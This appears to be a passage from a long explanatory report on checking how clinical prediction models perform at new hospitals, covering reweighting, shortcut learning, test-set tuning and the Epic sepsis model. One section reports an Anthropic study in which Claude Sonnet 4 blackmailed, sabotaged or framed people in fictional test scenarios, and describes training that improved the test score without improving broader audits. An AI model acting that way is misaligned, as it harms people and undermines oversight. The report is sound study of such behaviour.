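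Outcomes need the same check, because hospitals measure them differently. Van Calster and colleagues describe a review of 27 studies of models for delirium (acute confusion). The studies identified delirium through nurses' observations, formal tests or later chart reviews, and staff assessed patients once a day in some places and more often in others. A hospital that assesses patients more often will record more delirium among identical patients, just as a change in the definition of sepsis changes the number of cases. Van Calster and colleagues also warn that a model built on rough measurements can do worse when a new hospital measures the same inputs under a stricter protocol.

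### Compare the two populations

Once the data match, the investigator can measure how much the patients differ. One common tool is a membership model, a classifier that predicts from a patient's characteristics which dataset the patient comes from. The investigator combines the two datasets, labels each patient as "development" or "external", and fits the model to those labels. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, it cannot distinguish the datasets, and case mix (at least in the measured inputs) is unlikely to explain a lower score. If its AUROC is close to 1, the two groups hardly overlap. The inputs with the most weight in the membership model differ most between the datasets, though they may not be the ones that matter for predicting the outcome.

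A membership model is usually a logistic regression, which can miss important differences. Suppose the development hospital treats patients of all ages, while the new one treats only the very young and the very old. If the average age is the same, a logistic regression on age alone may find no difference. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found a related problem in simulated data, where the regression sometimes rated distant points as more similar to the development data than closer ones. A more flexible classifier avoids some of these errors, but it still learns what separates two particular datasets, so each new hospital needs a new membership model and access to the development data.

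Alternatively, clinical experts can judge how closely the new patients resemble those used to develop the model. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, the full report of the project behind the study by Gulati and colleagues, also covers about 2,000 published validations of cardiovascular models. The median loss of discrimination was 3.7% where the two groups of patients were closely matched, 9.0% where they were related, and 17.2% where they were only distantly related. These judgements took experts a lot of work because they often depended on details such as the years of enrolment or patients' other illnesses.

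Similarity matters for calibration too. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied models that predicted whether cancer would return within five years in patients who had undergone surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The patients came from six surgical centres in the United States, Europe and Japan. Five centres supplied patients who had surgery alone. The researchers trained models on each of these five groups and tested them on the other four, which gave 20 pairs of training and test groups. They then did the same with five groups who also had chemotherapy.

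They measured the difference between two groups with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ P(z) · log(P(z)/Q(z)),

where z is a combination of inputs and outcome, P is its frequency in the training group and Q its frequency in the test group. The divergence is zero if the groups have the same distribution and grows as they become less alike. The measure of calibration was the average absolute difference between predicted and observed risk. The rank correlation between the two was 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy, so calibration was generally worse where the groups differed more.

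For example, models trained on patients treated only with surgery at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore were off by less than 10 percentage points on average in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but by almost 35 points in Graz. Five years after surgery, 22% of the Johns Hopkins patients were alive without a recurrence, compared with about 25% in Rotterdam and Yokohama and 62% in Graz.

The correlations are less informative than they look because the divergence includes the outcome, and a large difference in how often cancer returns almost automatically produces poor calibration. The difference in average recurrence alone correlated with calibration about as well as the full measure did (0.80 and 0.74). A hospital choosing among published models can still use this result by comparing its own recurrence rate with the developers' before testing anything. But the result does not explain why the recurrence rates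 differ. The 20 pairs also reuse the same five groups, so they provide less independent evidence than 20 separate tests would.

Well-calibrated models were not always useful either. Models trained in Graz were well calibrated in Cleveland, where recurrence was also relatively low. But they predicted a risk between about 20% and 45% for nearly all patients there, and using them to choose patients for chemotherapy was hardly better than treating everyone.

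### Reweight the external data

If the external patients differ from the development patients, an investigator can estimate how the model would have scored had the two groups been similar. The investigator weights each external patient by the share of such patients in the development data divided by their share in the external data.

The earlier alert was wrong for 5% of surgical patients and 20% of medical patients. In development, 80% of patients were surgical, so the overall error rate was 8%. If only 30% of patients at the new hospital are surgical, and the alert is still wrong for 5% of them but for 30% of medical patients, the overall error rate rises to 22.5%.

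1. Surgical patients get a weight of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67.
2. Medical patients get a weight of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.
3. The weighted error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

With the development hospital's mix of patients, the error rate would therefore have risen by only 2 percentage points, from 8% to 10%. The other 12.5 points come from the different mix.

That split depends on which hospital's patient mix the investigator holds fixed. If the alert had kept its original error rates, the new hospital's overall error rate would have been 15.5%. Using the new hospital's mix, the alert's worse performance on medical patients therefore accounts for 7 points of the increase, and the change in mix accounts for 7.5. Both calculations are correct. Using the original hospital's mix suits a developer who wants to know whether the model still works for the original kind of patient, while the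 new hospital is better served by using its own mix, because those are the patients it treats.

With dozens of inputs, there are too many combinations to count how often each occurs, so the investigator estimates the weights using a membership model, which gives each patient a probability m of coming from the development data. The weight is proportional to m/(1 − m), so a patient with m = 0.8 gets a relative weight of 4, and one with m = 0.2 gets 0.25. The investigator can then calculate any performance measure with these weights, including AUROC.

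Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few patients can have a large influence on it. In the example, 1,000 external patients with these weights give about as precise an estimate as 460 unweighted ones. More extreme weights can reduce this number much further.

### Score similar and dissimilar patients separately

A reweighted score is still an average, and it gives little weight to patients unlike those in the development data, for whom the model may fail. The last step is therefore to group the external patients by how closely they resemble the development data and score each group separately.

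Azizmalayeri and colleagues did this for models that predict death within 30 days of a heart-valve replacement done through a blood vessel instead of by open surgery. They used records of 10,693 patients from the five largest centres in a Dutch registry. In each of five rounds, they fitted a logistic regression to data from four centres and tested it on the fifth.

The researchers measured similarity with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record and then reconstructs it. Because the network trains only on development patients, it reconstructs records like theirs well and unusual ones badly, so a larger error indicates a more unusual patient. The researchers set the boundary so that about 90% of the development patients would count as similar. Developers can share the trained network with other hospitals without sharing patients' records.

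They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for a death and 0 for survival. A lower score is better. Unlike the AUROC, the Brier score for a whole hospital is the weighted average of the scores for its similar and dissimilar patients.

In the ordinary external test, the results at hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5 did not match the internal validation. After the researchers reweighted the external patients, the gap shrank or disappeared at hospitals 1, 3 and 4 but remained larger at hospital 5. The gaps at hospitals 1, 3 and 4 were therefore largely due to differences in patients' measured characteristics. At hospital 4, the error increased gradually as patients became less similar, then rose sharply in the least similar tenth. A hospital like this might keep the model but withhold its predictions for the most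 unusual patients.

At all five hospitals, the model did clearly worse on dissimilar patients than on similar ones. Dissimilar patients made up a substantial share at hospitals 1, 4 and 5, but only a small share at hospitals 2 and 3. Withholding predictions for them would leave many people without one at the first three hospitals, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues recommend adapting the model there. Part of the difference in Brier score may be due to more deaths among dissimilar patients, since the score tends to rise with the death rate, at least while deaths are rare. But the AUROC, which does not depend on the death rate in this way, also differed between the two groups.

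### What reweighting cannot settle

Hospital 5 shows the main limit of the method. Its death rate was 2.7%, against 3.4% at the other four hospitals. Reweighting raised it only to 2.8%, so the measured characteristics explained little of the difference. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that patients with the same characteristics may have had a different risk there, which would be a concept shift. The difference could also easily be due to chance, since the hospital had about 45 deaths among 1,672 patients and a rate of 3.4% would have given about 57.

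Even a difference too large to be luck could have several explanations. Surgeons at one hospital might accept frailer patients than surgeons at another. If the records do not include frailty, two 80-year-olds with the same test results would look identical, even though the frailer one has a higher risk of death. The relation between the recorded inputs and death would then appear to have changed, when the real difference is in the patients' frailty. Better aftercare or a different way of recording an input could produce the same pattern. To distinguish between these explanations, the investigator needs new information, such as a frailty score for a sample of patients or a second measurement with the other hospital's equipment.

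Reweighting also requires overlap between the two hospitals' patients. If the development hospital treated transplant patients and the new one does not, reweighting cannot estimate how well the model would do on transplant patients with the new hospital's equipment and staff. If the new hospital has only three such patients, each gets a very large weight, and the result may depend mainly on what happened to those three. If the new hospital has kinds of patients that the developers never saw, those patients get weights near zero and barely affect the reweighted score. An investigator should look at the distribution of the weights before trusting the result.

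A model can perform worse at a new site even when the range of each input overlaps heavily with the range at the original site. Bohlen and colleagues found that input ranges in Dresden and Boston overlapped by more than 90%, yet every type of model they tested lost performance when moved between the two.

### Two baselines for a drop

So far the baseline has been the model's own earlier score. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a model can also compare its score with that of a model trained on the hospital's own patients, and the two comparisons can give very different impressions.

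*Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction of Mortality in Elderly Patients* (2020) reports models that predict death in older patients with several failing organs. They were built from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston data, and the multi-hospital dataset eICU. The table lists those results first, then results for the models that Bohlen and colleagues moved from Boston to Dresden. These models predict whether a patient will stay in intensive care for at least seven days and whether the patient will return within 72 hours of leaving. They use XGBoost, a complex method that combines many decision trees. The local scores come from the best model trained in Dresden.

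| Model moved | AUROC at home | AUROC at new site | Local model's AUROC | Loss against own score | Loss against local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Boston to eICU | 0.866 | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| Death, eICU to Boston | 0.849 | 0.823 | 0.866 | 0.026 | 0.043 |
| Long stay, Boston to Dresden | 0.784 | 0.583 | 0.737 | 0.201 | 0.154 |
| Return, Boston to Dresden | 0.646 | 0.554 | 0.642 | 0.092 | 0.088 |

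The first two models' scores dropped by almost the same amount. But deaths were easier to predict in Boston than in eICU, so the model that moved to Boston was much further behind a local model. For long stays in Dresden, about 0.05 of the 0.20 drop reflects a harder task, since even the best local model scored only 0.737. Dresden would lose the other 0.15 by using the Boston model instead of a local one.

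A model's score can drop only slightly at a new hospital and still be far below what is achievable there. When Bohlen and colleagues moved a logistic regression for predicting long stays from Dresden to Boston, its score fell by only 0.008. However, no Dresden model had scored above 0.737 at home, so this one scored at most 0.729 in Boston, where the best local model reached 0.784. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) describes a similar case, in which a model from eICU did not reach the AUROC of 0.824 achievable in MIMIC.

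Retraining an imported model is another way to estimate the second kind of loss. In *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, De Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023) tested a model at a second specialist hospital with similar patients. According to a summary of their study, the original model had an AUROC of 0.72, which rose to 0.79 after retraining and recalibration at the new hospital. The patients there evidently differed enough from one another for a model to score higher than the original did.

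Bohlen and colleagues compared six types of model and found that simpler ones transferred better between hospitals. When predicting long stays, logistic regression lost 0.150 in Dresden, against 0.201 for XGBoost. The simpler models also scored best after the move, which matters because a model can lose little simply by starting out poor. In all three tasks (the third was predicting death) and in both directions, the best imported model was either logistic regression or an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input. XGBoost was often the best model at the hospital where it was trained, but neither it nor neural networks were ever best after the move. The curves for individual inputs looked similar in simple and complex models, so the complex models' extra loss probably came from subtler patterns specific to one hospital. With only two hospitals, the study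 cannot show how widely this holds.

The researchers also estimated how many local patients a hospital needs before outside data stop helping. They compared models for predicting deaths in Dresden that were trained only on local patients with models trained on the same patients plus 55,832 records from Boston. The local-only models began to perform better at about 500 patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for the explainable boosting machine and 4,250 for XGBoost.

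*Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) is more favourable to outside data. It found that a hospital needed a large sample of its own before its model came close to one trained on pooled data from other hospitals. The two results are compatible if the variety of the outside data matters as well as its quantity. The Dresden study took its outside data from a single hospital in another country, whereas records from many hospitals are more likely to include patients and recording habits like those of the new site. A small hospital should compare an imported model with a simple local one, and trust the imported model more if it was developed with data from many places.

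## What a held-out test set can and cannot show

A model that does badly at a new hospital often has a good score on a held-out test set, and that score may well be correct. But the score doesn't show which signals the predictions depend on. A model that detects broken bones can get the same held-out score as one that detects which X-ray machine took the picture, but only the first will be useful at a hospital with different machines.

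### Why a random split rewards shortcuts

A shortcut is a signal that predicts the outcome in the development data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. Suppose a hospital has two X-ray machines that take equal numbers of hip images. The emergency department uses one, mostly for people who have fallen, and 10% of its images show a fracture. An outpatient clinic uses the other, mostly for people with long-standing pain, and 2% of its images show a fracture.

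1. Each machine leaves traces in its images, such as a typical contrast or markings near the edge.
2. The developers assign images at random to a training set and a test set. Both sets contain images from both machines, with fracture rates of about 10% and 2%.
3. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error. The traces help with this, so the model learns to give higher scores to images from the emergency department's machine.
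4. The same rule works equally well in the test set. A model that ignored the bones and scored images only by machine would have an AUROC of 0.68.
5. At a hospital that uses one machine for everybody, that model would have an AUROC of 0.5.

Careful developers keep all of a patient's images on the same side of the training-test split, so that a model cannot score well by recognising individual patients. But both sides still share the same machines, ward routines and doctors' habits in ordering tests, and a model can score well by relying on those. Leaving whole hospitals out of the training data is a better safeguard.

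A model can rely on a shortcut even when the real signal is available. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied simple classifiers on tasks that were easy to solve without a shortcut, and found that standard training could still make them rely on one. They traced this to two kinds of imbalance that a shortcut creates in the training data, one geometric and one statistical. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, cite other work in which neural networks tended to use simple features and sometimes failed to use complex ones that predicted better. The traces a scanner leaves in an image are often simpler than a hairline fracture, so a model may learn to use the traces instead.

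### The hip-fracture experiment

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tested directly whether a model used shortcuts. They collected 23,557 hip X-rays from about 9,000 patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. About 3% showed a fracture, according to the radiologists' notes. They trained on three quarters of the images and tested on the rest, with no patient in both sets. They used a neural network trained on everyday photographs to turn each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, condensed these to ten, and fitted a logistic regression to those.

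The method used to predict fracture from the images also predicted all five patient traits and all 14 facts about the hospital's process better than chance. It identified the scanner model almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00). Its AUROC was 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority and 0.78 for fracture.

The researchers then tried to find out where the 0.78 came from. They matched each of the 207 fracture images in the test set with an image without a fracture that was as similar as possible on a list of recorded variables, so those variables could no longer help separate the two groups.

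| How the researchers chose the images without a fracture | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables (also body mass index, pain and recent falls) | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital-process variables | 0.52 |

Once the comparison images came from similar patients, scanners and types of order, the model's fracture detection was consistent with guessing (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem. The hospital-process variables alone predicted fracture better (0.89) than the image model did, and adding the image did not improve their prediction.

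Matching makes patients more alike, so it could in principle have lowered a good model's score too, but a model that detects the break itself should still separate a broken hip from an intact one, however similar the patients are. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a hip-fracture model from Adelaide, whose AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The Adelaide records had fewer variables to match on, so this was a weaker test. The Adelaide model also had advantages. Its developers had cropped the images to the hip joint, which removes the edges where traces of the scanner may appear, and had kept a much higher resolution. They also had twice as many training images, and 12% of them showed a fracture.

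The New York model, by contrast, was likely to learn a shortcut, because it had only 572 training images with a fracture and the type of scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers it used. So the experiment proves that a respectable held-out score can come entirely from shortcuts, but not that this is common. The score of 0.52 is also not a forecast for a new hospital, because the model might still score close to 0.78 where staff assign patients to scanners in the same way as in New York.

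Even there, the model could mislead a radiologist who knows that a patient has fallen. A radiologist who treats the model's score as separate evidence drawn from the image may count the fall twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that treats the score and the patient's details as independent. The formula reached an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a single model that combined the image with the same details, so the drop in this case was small.

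### Predictions that depend on doctors' decisions

Medical records contain a similar signal, because doctors order more tests and treatments for patients they are worried about. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how much a model can predict from such decisions alone, using 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Their main models used patients' demographic and admission details and the list of charges from the first day. The charges record that a patient had a troponin test, for example, but not the result. The models had no laboratory values, vital signs or doctors' notes. The researchers compared these models with published ones that had used full records from two hospitals.

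| Outcome | AUROC with first-day charges | AUROC with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call the difference modest. For deaths it is larger than that suggests, since the charges model puts 11 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order and the full-record model only 5. But the charges models had less than a full day of care to work from, because the data stopped at midnight. A patient who arrived at 11.30 p.m. contributed half an hour of charges. The table shows that a model can score well using doctors' decisions alone, but we can't use it to work out what share of a full-record model's performance comes from those decisions, because the two sets of models used different patients.

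Earlier research on blood tests supports the same conclusion. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite its finding that patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at an unusual hour were less likely to be alive three years later than patients with an abnormal count. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is usually worried about the patient. According to Badgeley and colleagues, the same research found that for 68% of the tests associated with mortality, the timing predicted death better than the result did.

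This differs from ordinary data leakage, in which a model uses information that would not have been available at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code or a note that a doctor wrote the next day. Developers can prevent leakage by reconstructing the record exactly as it stood when the prediction was made. But if a doctor orders a troponin test at 10.00, a prediction at 10.05 can legitimately use the order, because it is already in the record.

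Whether this is a problem depends on what the hospital uses the model for. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that models based on charges could help managers plan staffing, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that the information comes from doctors. But a hospital that wants a warning before anyone suspects a heart attack needs the model to work before anyone has ordered the test. The held-out patients' records include such orders, so the held-out score overstates how well the model would do without them. The model can also confuse a doctor who has already ordered the test. If the result is normal, the doctor may rule out a heart attack while the model still reports a high risk because of the order.

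Yang and colleagues point out that neither a leakage check nor an external validation is enough to show whether a model will help doctors before they suspect a problem. If doctors at a second hospital order the same tests for the same reasons, the model will do well there too but still be of little help at that stage. Removing the orders from the data may not be enough either, since a worried team also measures blood pressure more often. For sepsis, researchers can test this better by scoring only predictions made before treatment began.

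### Three failures that look alike

A disappointing result at a new hospital can also have causes other than a shortcut. The model may have overfitted to chance patterns in its training data, the developers may have tuned it repeatedly against the test set, or the new hospital's patients, equipment or practices may differ from those at the original hospital. The invented AUROCs below show what each failure looks like when it occurs alone.

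| Failure | Training data | Held-out test set | New patients, same hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the training data | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Repeated tuning against the test set | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Distribution shift | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A held-out test reveals overfitting immediately, because the score falls from 0.95 on the training data to 0.80 on the held-out data. It cannot distinguish tuning from distribution shift, because in both cases the developers report 0.85 and the new hospital gets 0.80. Telling them apart requires testing the model on new patients from the original hospital, preferably ones who arrived before much else had changed there. Shortcuts belong in the last row because they do no harm until the model is used at a different hospital.

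Tuning inflates a score because the best of many results is partly due to luck. Suppose a team compares 100 versions of a model on 1,000 test patients, and every version is really right 85% of the time. By chance, the scores will vary with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, and the best version will probably score nearly 88%. With 10,000 test patients, it would score about 86%. These figures assume the versions make unrelated errors. Versions of the same model usually share many errors, which makes the effect smaller.

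### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

The best-known attempt to separate these causes comes from outside medicine. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for about a decade researchers competed to build the most accurate model for classifying its test images. Because they kept reusing the same test images, many people suspected that the scores reflected tuning to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers nearly the same instructions for checking the labels.

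Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 83% to 72%. Let P be the distribution behind the original test set and Q the one behind the new set. Let L and L′ be a model's average loss on the two sets, and let R(P) and R(Q) be its expected loss under each distribution, as before. The increase in loss then has three parts:

L′ − L = [R(P) − L] + [R(Q) − R(P)] + [L′ − R(Q)].

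The first part is the effect of tuning, which makes L too low. The second is distribution shift, and the third is chance in drawing the new images. Overfitting to the training data is not one of the parts because it raises the loss on both test sets.

Chance was too small to explain the drop, since with 10,000 images it accounts for about one point in either direction. Recht and colleagues also compared older and newer models, and found that the newer ones lost slightly less. If tuning against the test set were the cause, the newer models should have lost the most, because they had gone through more rounds of it. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell by 12.5 points and the best model by 10.7. Across all the models, each extra point on the original test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

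That leaves distribution shift, which the researchers had tried to avoid. They found a likely source in the paid workers' choices. For each photograph, the researchers recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object in question. They built three test sets from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 12 points lower on the set that best matched the original rate of agreement, 3 points lower on a set with higher agreement, and 2 points higher on the photographs with the most agreement. The rates were rough estimates because as few as ten workers judged each photograph, so the matched set may have been harder than intended.

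The comparison cannot rule out the possibility that tuning inflated all the scores by the same amount, because newer models would then have lost no more than older ones. The result also may not carry over to a small medical study. A team that compares dozens of versions on a few hundred patients is far more likely than the ImageNet researchers were to pick a version that scored well by chance.

### Whether rankings survive a shift

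Although every score fell, the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Each image has a difficulty, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a single level of skill, s. Accuracy on a test set is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On a test set with μ = 0 and σ = 1, a classifier with skill 1.5 is right 86% of the time and one with skill 1 is right 76% of the time. If the average difficulty rises to 0.5, their accuracies fall to 76% and 64%. Both do worse, but the better one stays ahead. This is true of any two test sets in the model, because accuracy always rises with skill.

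Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern much more widely. Across many kinds of model, accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on shifted data for photographs, satellite images and wildlife camera images. The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions of images and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, so a hospital cannot assume that the model with the best held-out score will also be the best of the candidates locally.

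The difficulty model assumes that each classifier has one skill that applies everywhere, but a shortcut helps at one hospital and may do harm at another. This suggests that the pattern should fail when classifiers use shortcuts, and two papers support this. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that errors in the data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to destroy the correlation. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and showed that the correlation disappears under those conditions. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined still had the correlation. They conclude that these benchmarks probably do not test for harmful shortcuts, so good results on them are weak evidence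 that shortcuts are rare.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts inside the benchmarks. They trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, using images from four datasets, and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on familiar and on new X-rays was 0.86. The researchers then searched for a subset of the new images with as low a correlation as possible, and found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, where it was −0.60. In that subset, models that were more accurate on familiar X-rays tended to be less accurate on the new ones.

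Anyone who searches through enough subsets will find something odd, so the researchers checked the result on models not used in the search. It held for those models, though more weakly when they had a different type of architecture. Among the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, so the search had not simply selected the hardest images. Such subsets made up 25% and 40% of the tissue images from two hospitals, but only 6% of a collection of sketches.

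The −0.60 is less alarming than it looks, because a correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how steep it is. The better models still did better over all 71,433 images, so their gains on the remaining 23% must have outweighed their losses on the 77%, which means the average gain per image was more than three times the average loss. A hospital that chose the best model by held-out score would have made a good choice on average, but a poor one for some groups of patients. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models that did better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest outline or disease of the lining of the lungs.

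They also tested general-purpose models that handle both images and text, without training them on the task. The correlation on the selected X-rays was 0.94. The researchers warn against reading this as a sign of robustness, because the models may already have been trained on the public datasets, and if not, both groups of X-rays were equally new to them.

Rankings have changed in hospital data too. XGBoost was often the best method when tested at the hospital where it was trained, but it lost its lead when models were moved between Dresden and Boston. The order of the four covid-19 models also reversed, but this is weaker evidence because they were developed on different patients, so their development scores were not comparable.

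### When a held-out test is enough

Held-out tests are still worth running because they detect overfitting with little effort and before any other hospital has to share data. They also help eliminate weak models. Few intensive-care models performed much better on outside data, so a model with a poor held-out score is unlikely to do well elsewhere. After a decade of heavy use, the ImageNet test set still ranked models in nearly the right order, which is strong evidence that reusing a large test set does less damage than many researchers feared.

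A ranking of models on held-out data is most likely to hold in a new setting when all the models trained on the same data, the gaps between them are larger than chance would produce, and the test set is large compared with the number of versions developers tried. The new setting must also make cases easier or harder for every model alike, without changing which shortcuts work. Nobody can check this condition with held-out data, and it is doubtful in hospitals, which differ in their scanners, ordering habits and record-keeping. Even if the ranking holds, the scores may fall, and a hospital that needs an AUROC of 0.80 gains little from knowing which model is best if that model has dropped to 0.74.

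### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also weaken a test without training on its questions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. One of Anthropic's tests places the model in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a version from 2025, misbehaved in 22% of cases.

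The researchers generated thousands of new situations with a similar structure and trained the model on responses that behaved well. With the first set of responses, the rate of misbehaviour on the original test fell only to 15%. With responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of these to about 1%. Those results alone would have made the problem look almost solved, but the training did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits, which covered a broader range of situations.

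This resembles tuning against a test set, although the model had not seen the test situations. A random split would not have revealed the problem, because situations held out from the new collection would have been just as similar to the training data. Kutasov and colleagues had more success training on a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This training lowered the rate on the original test by about as much, and the resulting model had the best overall result in the audits. The researchers could tell the two kinds of training apart only because they had kept the audits separate. The evidence comes from one company's models and mainly from one family of tests.

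## How to check the figures a developer reports

A developer's figure can be correct and still be a poor guide to how the model will perform at a particular hospital. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, but researchers at the University of Michigan measured 0.63. That gap of 0.13 to 0.20 is several times the average loss when a model moves to a new hospital. Much of the gap probably arose because Epic and the researchers made different decisions about who had sepsis and which predictions to count.

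### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic developed version 1 of its sepsis prediction model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It is a logistic regression whose inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Karandeep Singh's health system had licensed the model, but no one had independently validated its performance, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

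Singh and his colleagues tested the score on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The score reached the alert threshold of 6 in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so the sensitivity was 33% and the positive predictive value 12%. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the score missed, 60% still received antibiotics in time.

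### Why the two figures differed

Epic counted a patient as a case if the hospital had billed for sepsis. It dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss some cases. Defining cases and onset this way can make a model look better than it is. If nobody notices a patient's sepsis, the hospital doesn't bill for it, and the model's failure to alert counts as correct. If a doctor notices sepsis six hours after it begins, an alert five hours after it begins still counts as a prediction.

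The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria instead. A case had to meet the surveillance definition of the CDC, the US public health agency, or have a billing code plus signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. He thought the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients.

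In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) tested version 1 on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals. They used a label closer to Epic's, counting a stay as sepsis if it had any billing code for sepsis. The AUROC was 0.73, and at a threshold of 5 the positive predictive value was 44%. Much of the difference from Michigan's 12% arises because 18% of the Colorado stays counted as sepsis, against 7% at Michigan. With Michigan's share of cases, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a positive predictive value of about 20%.

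The Colorado alerts also came late. The score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff drew blood for a first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The delay may be partly because the model did not run in the emergency departments.

Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treating the patient for sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how much the model's performance depended on such late predictions. The study used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020 and took each patient's highest score up to one of three cut-off times.

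| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign of treatment. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. An alert would be most useful before the first order, but the model did no better than guessing in that period. Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 lies between the values in the first two rows of the table. The choice of which predictions to count could therefore explain the whole gap, even without a change of hospital.

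The 0.47 does not show that the model was worse than useless, or that its earlier success came entirely from doctors' orders. A model has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. A fall of about 0.09 may therefore be normal for earlier predictions, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. The cut-off also gives patients with sepsis fewer hours to reach a high maximum score, which may explain a result below 0.5. Yang and colleagues note more generally that such a cut-off changes which patients and predictions are in the test, so the drop does not directly measure how much doctors' judgement contributed.

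Differences between hospitals also mattered. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 1 at four health systems, using the same clinical definition at all four. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so Epic's original figure could have been about right for some hospitals even under a stricter definition.

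### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. According to its statement in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model.

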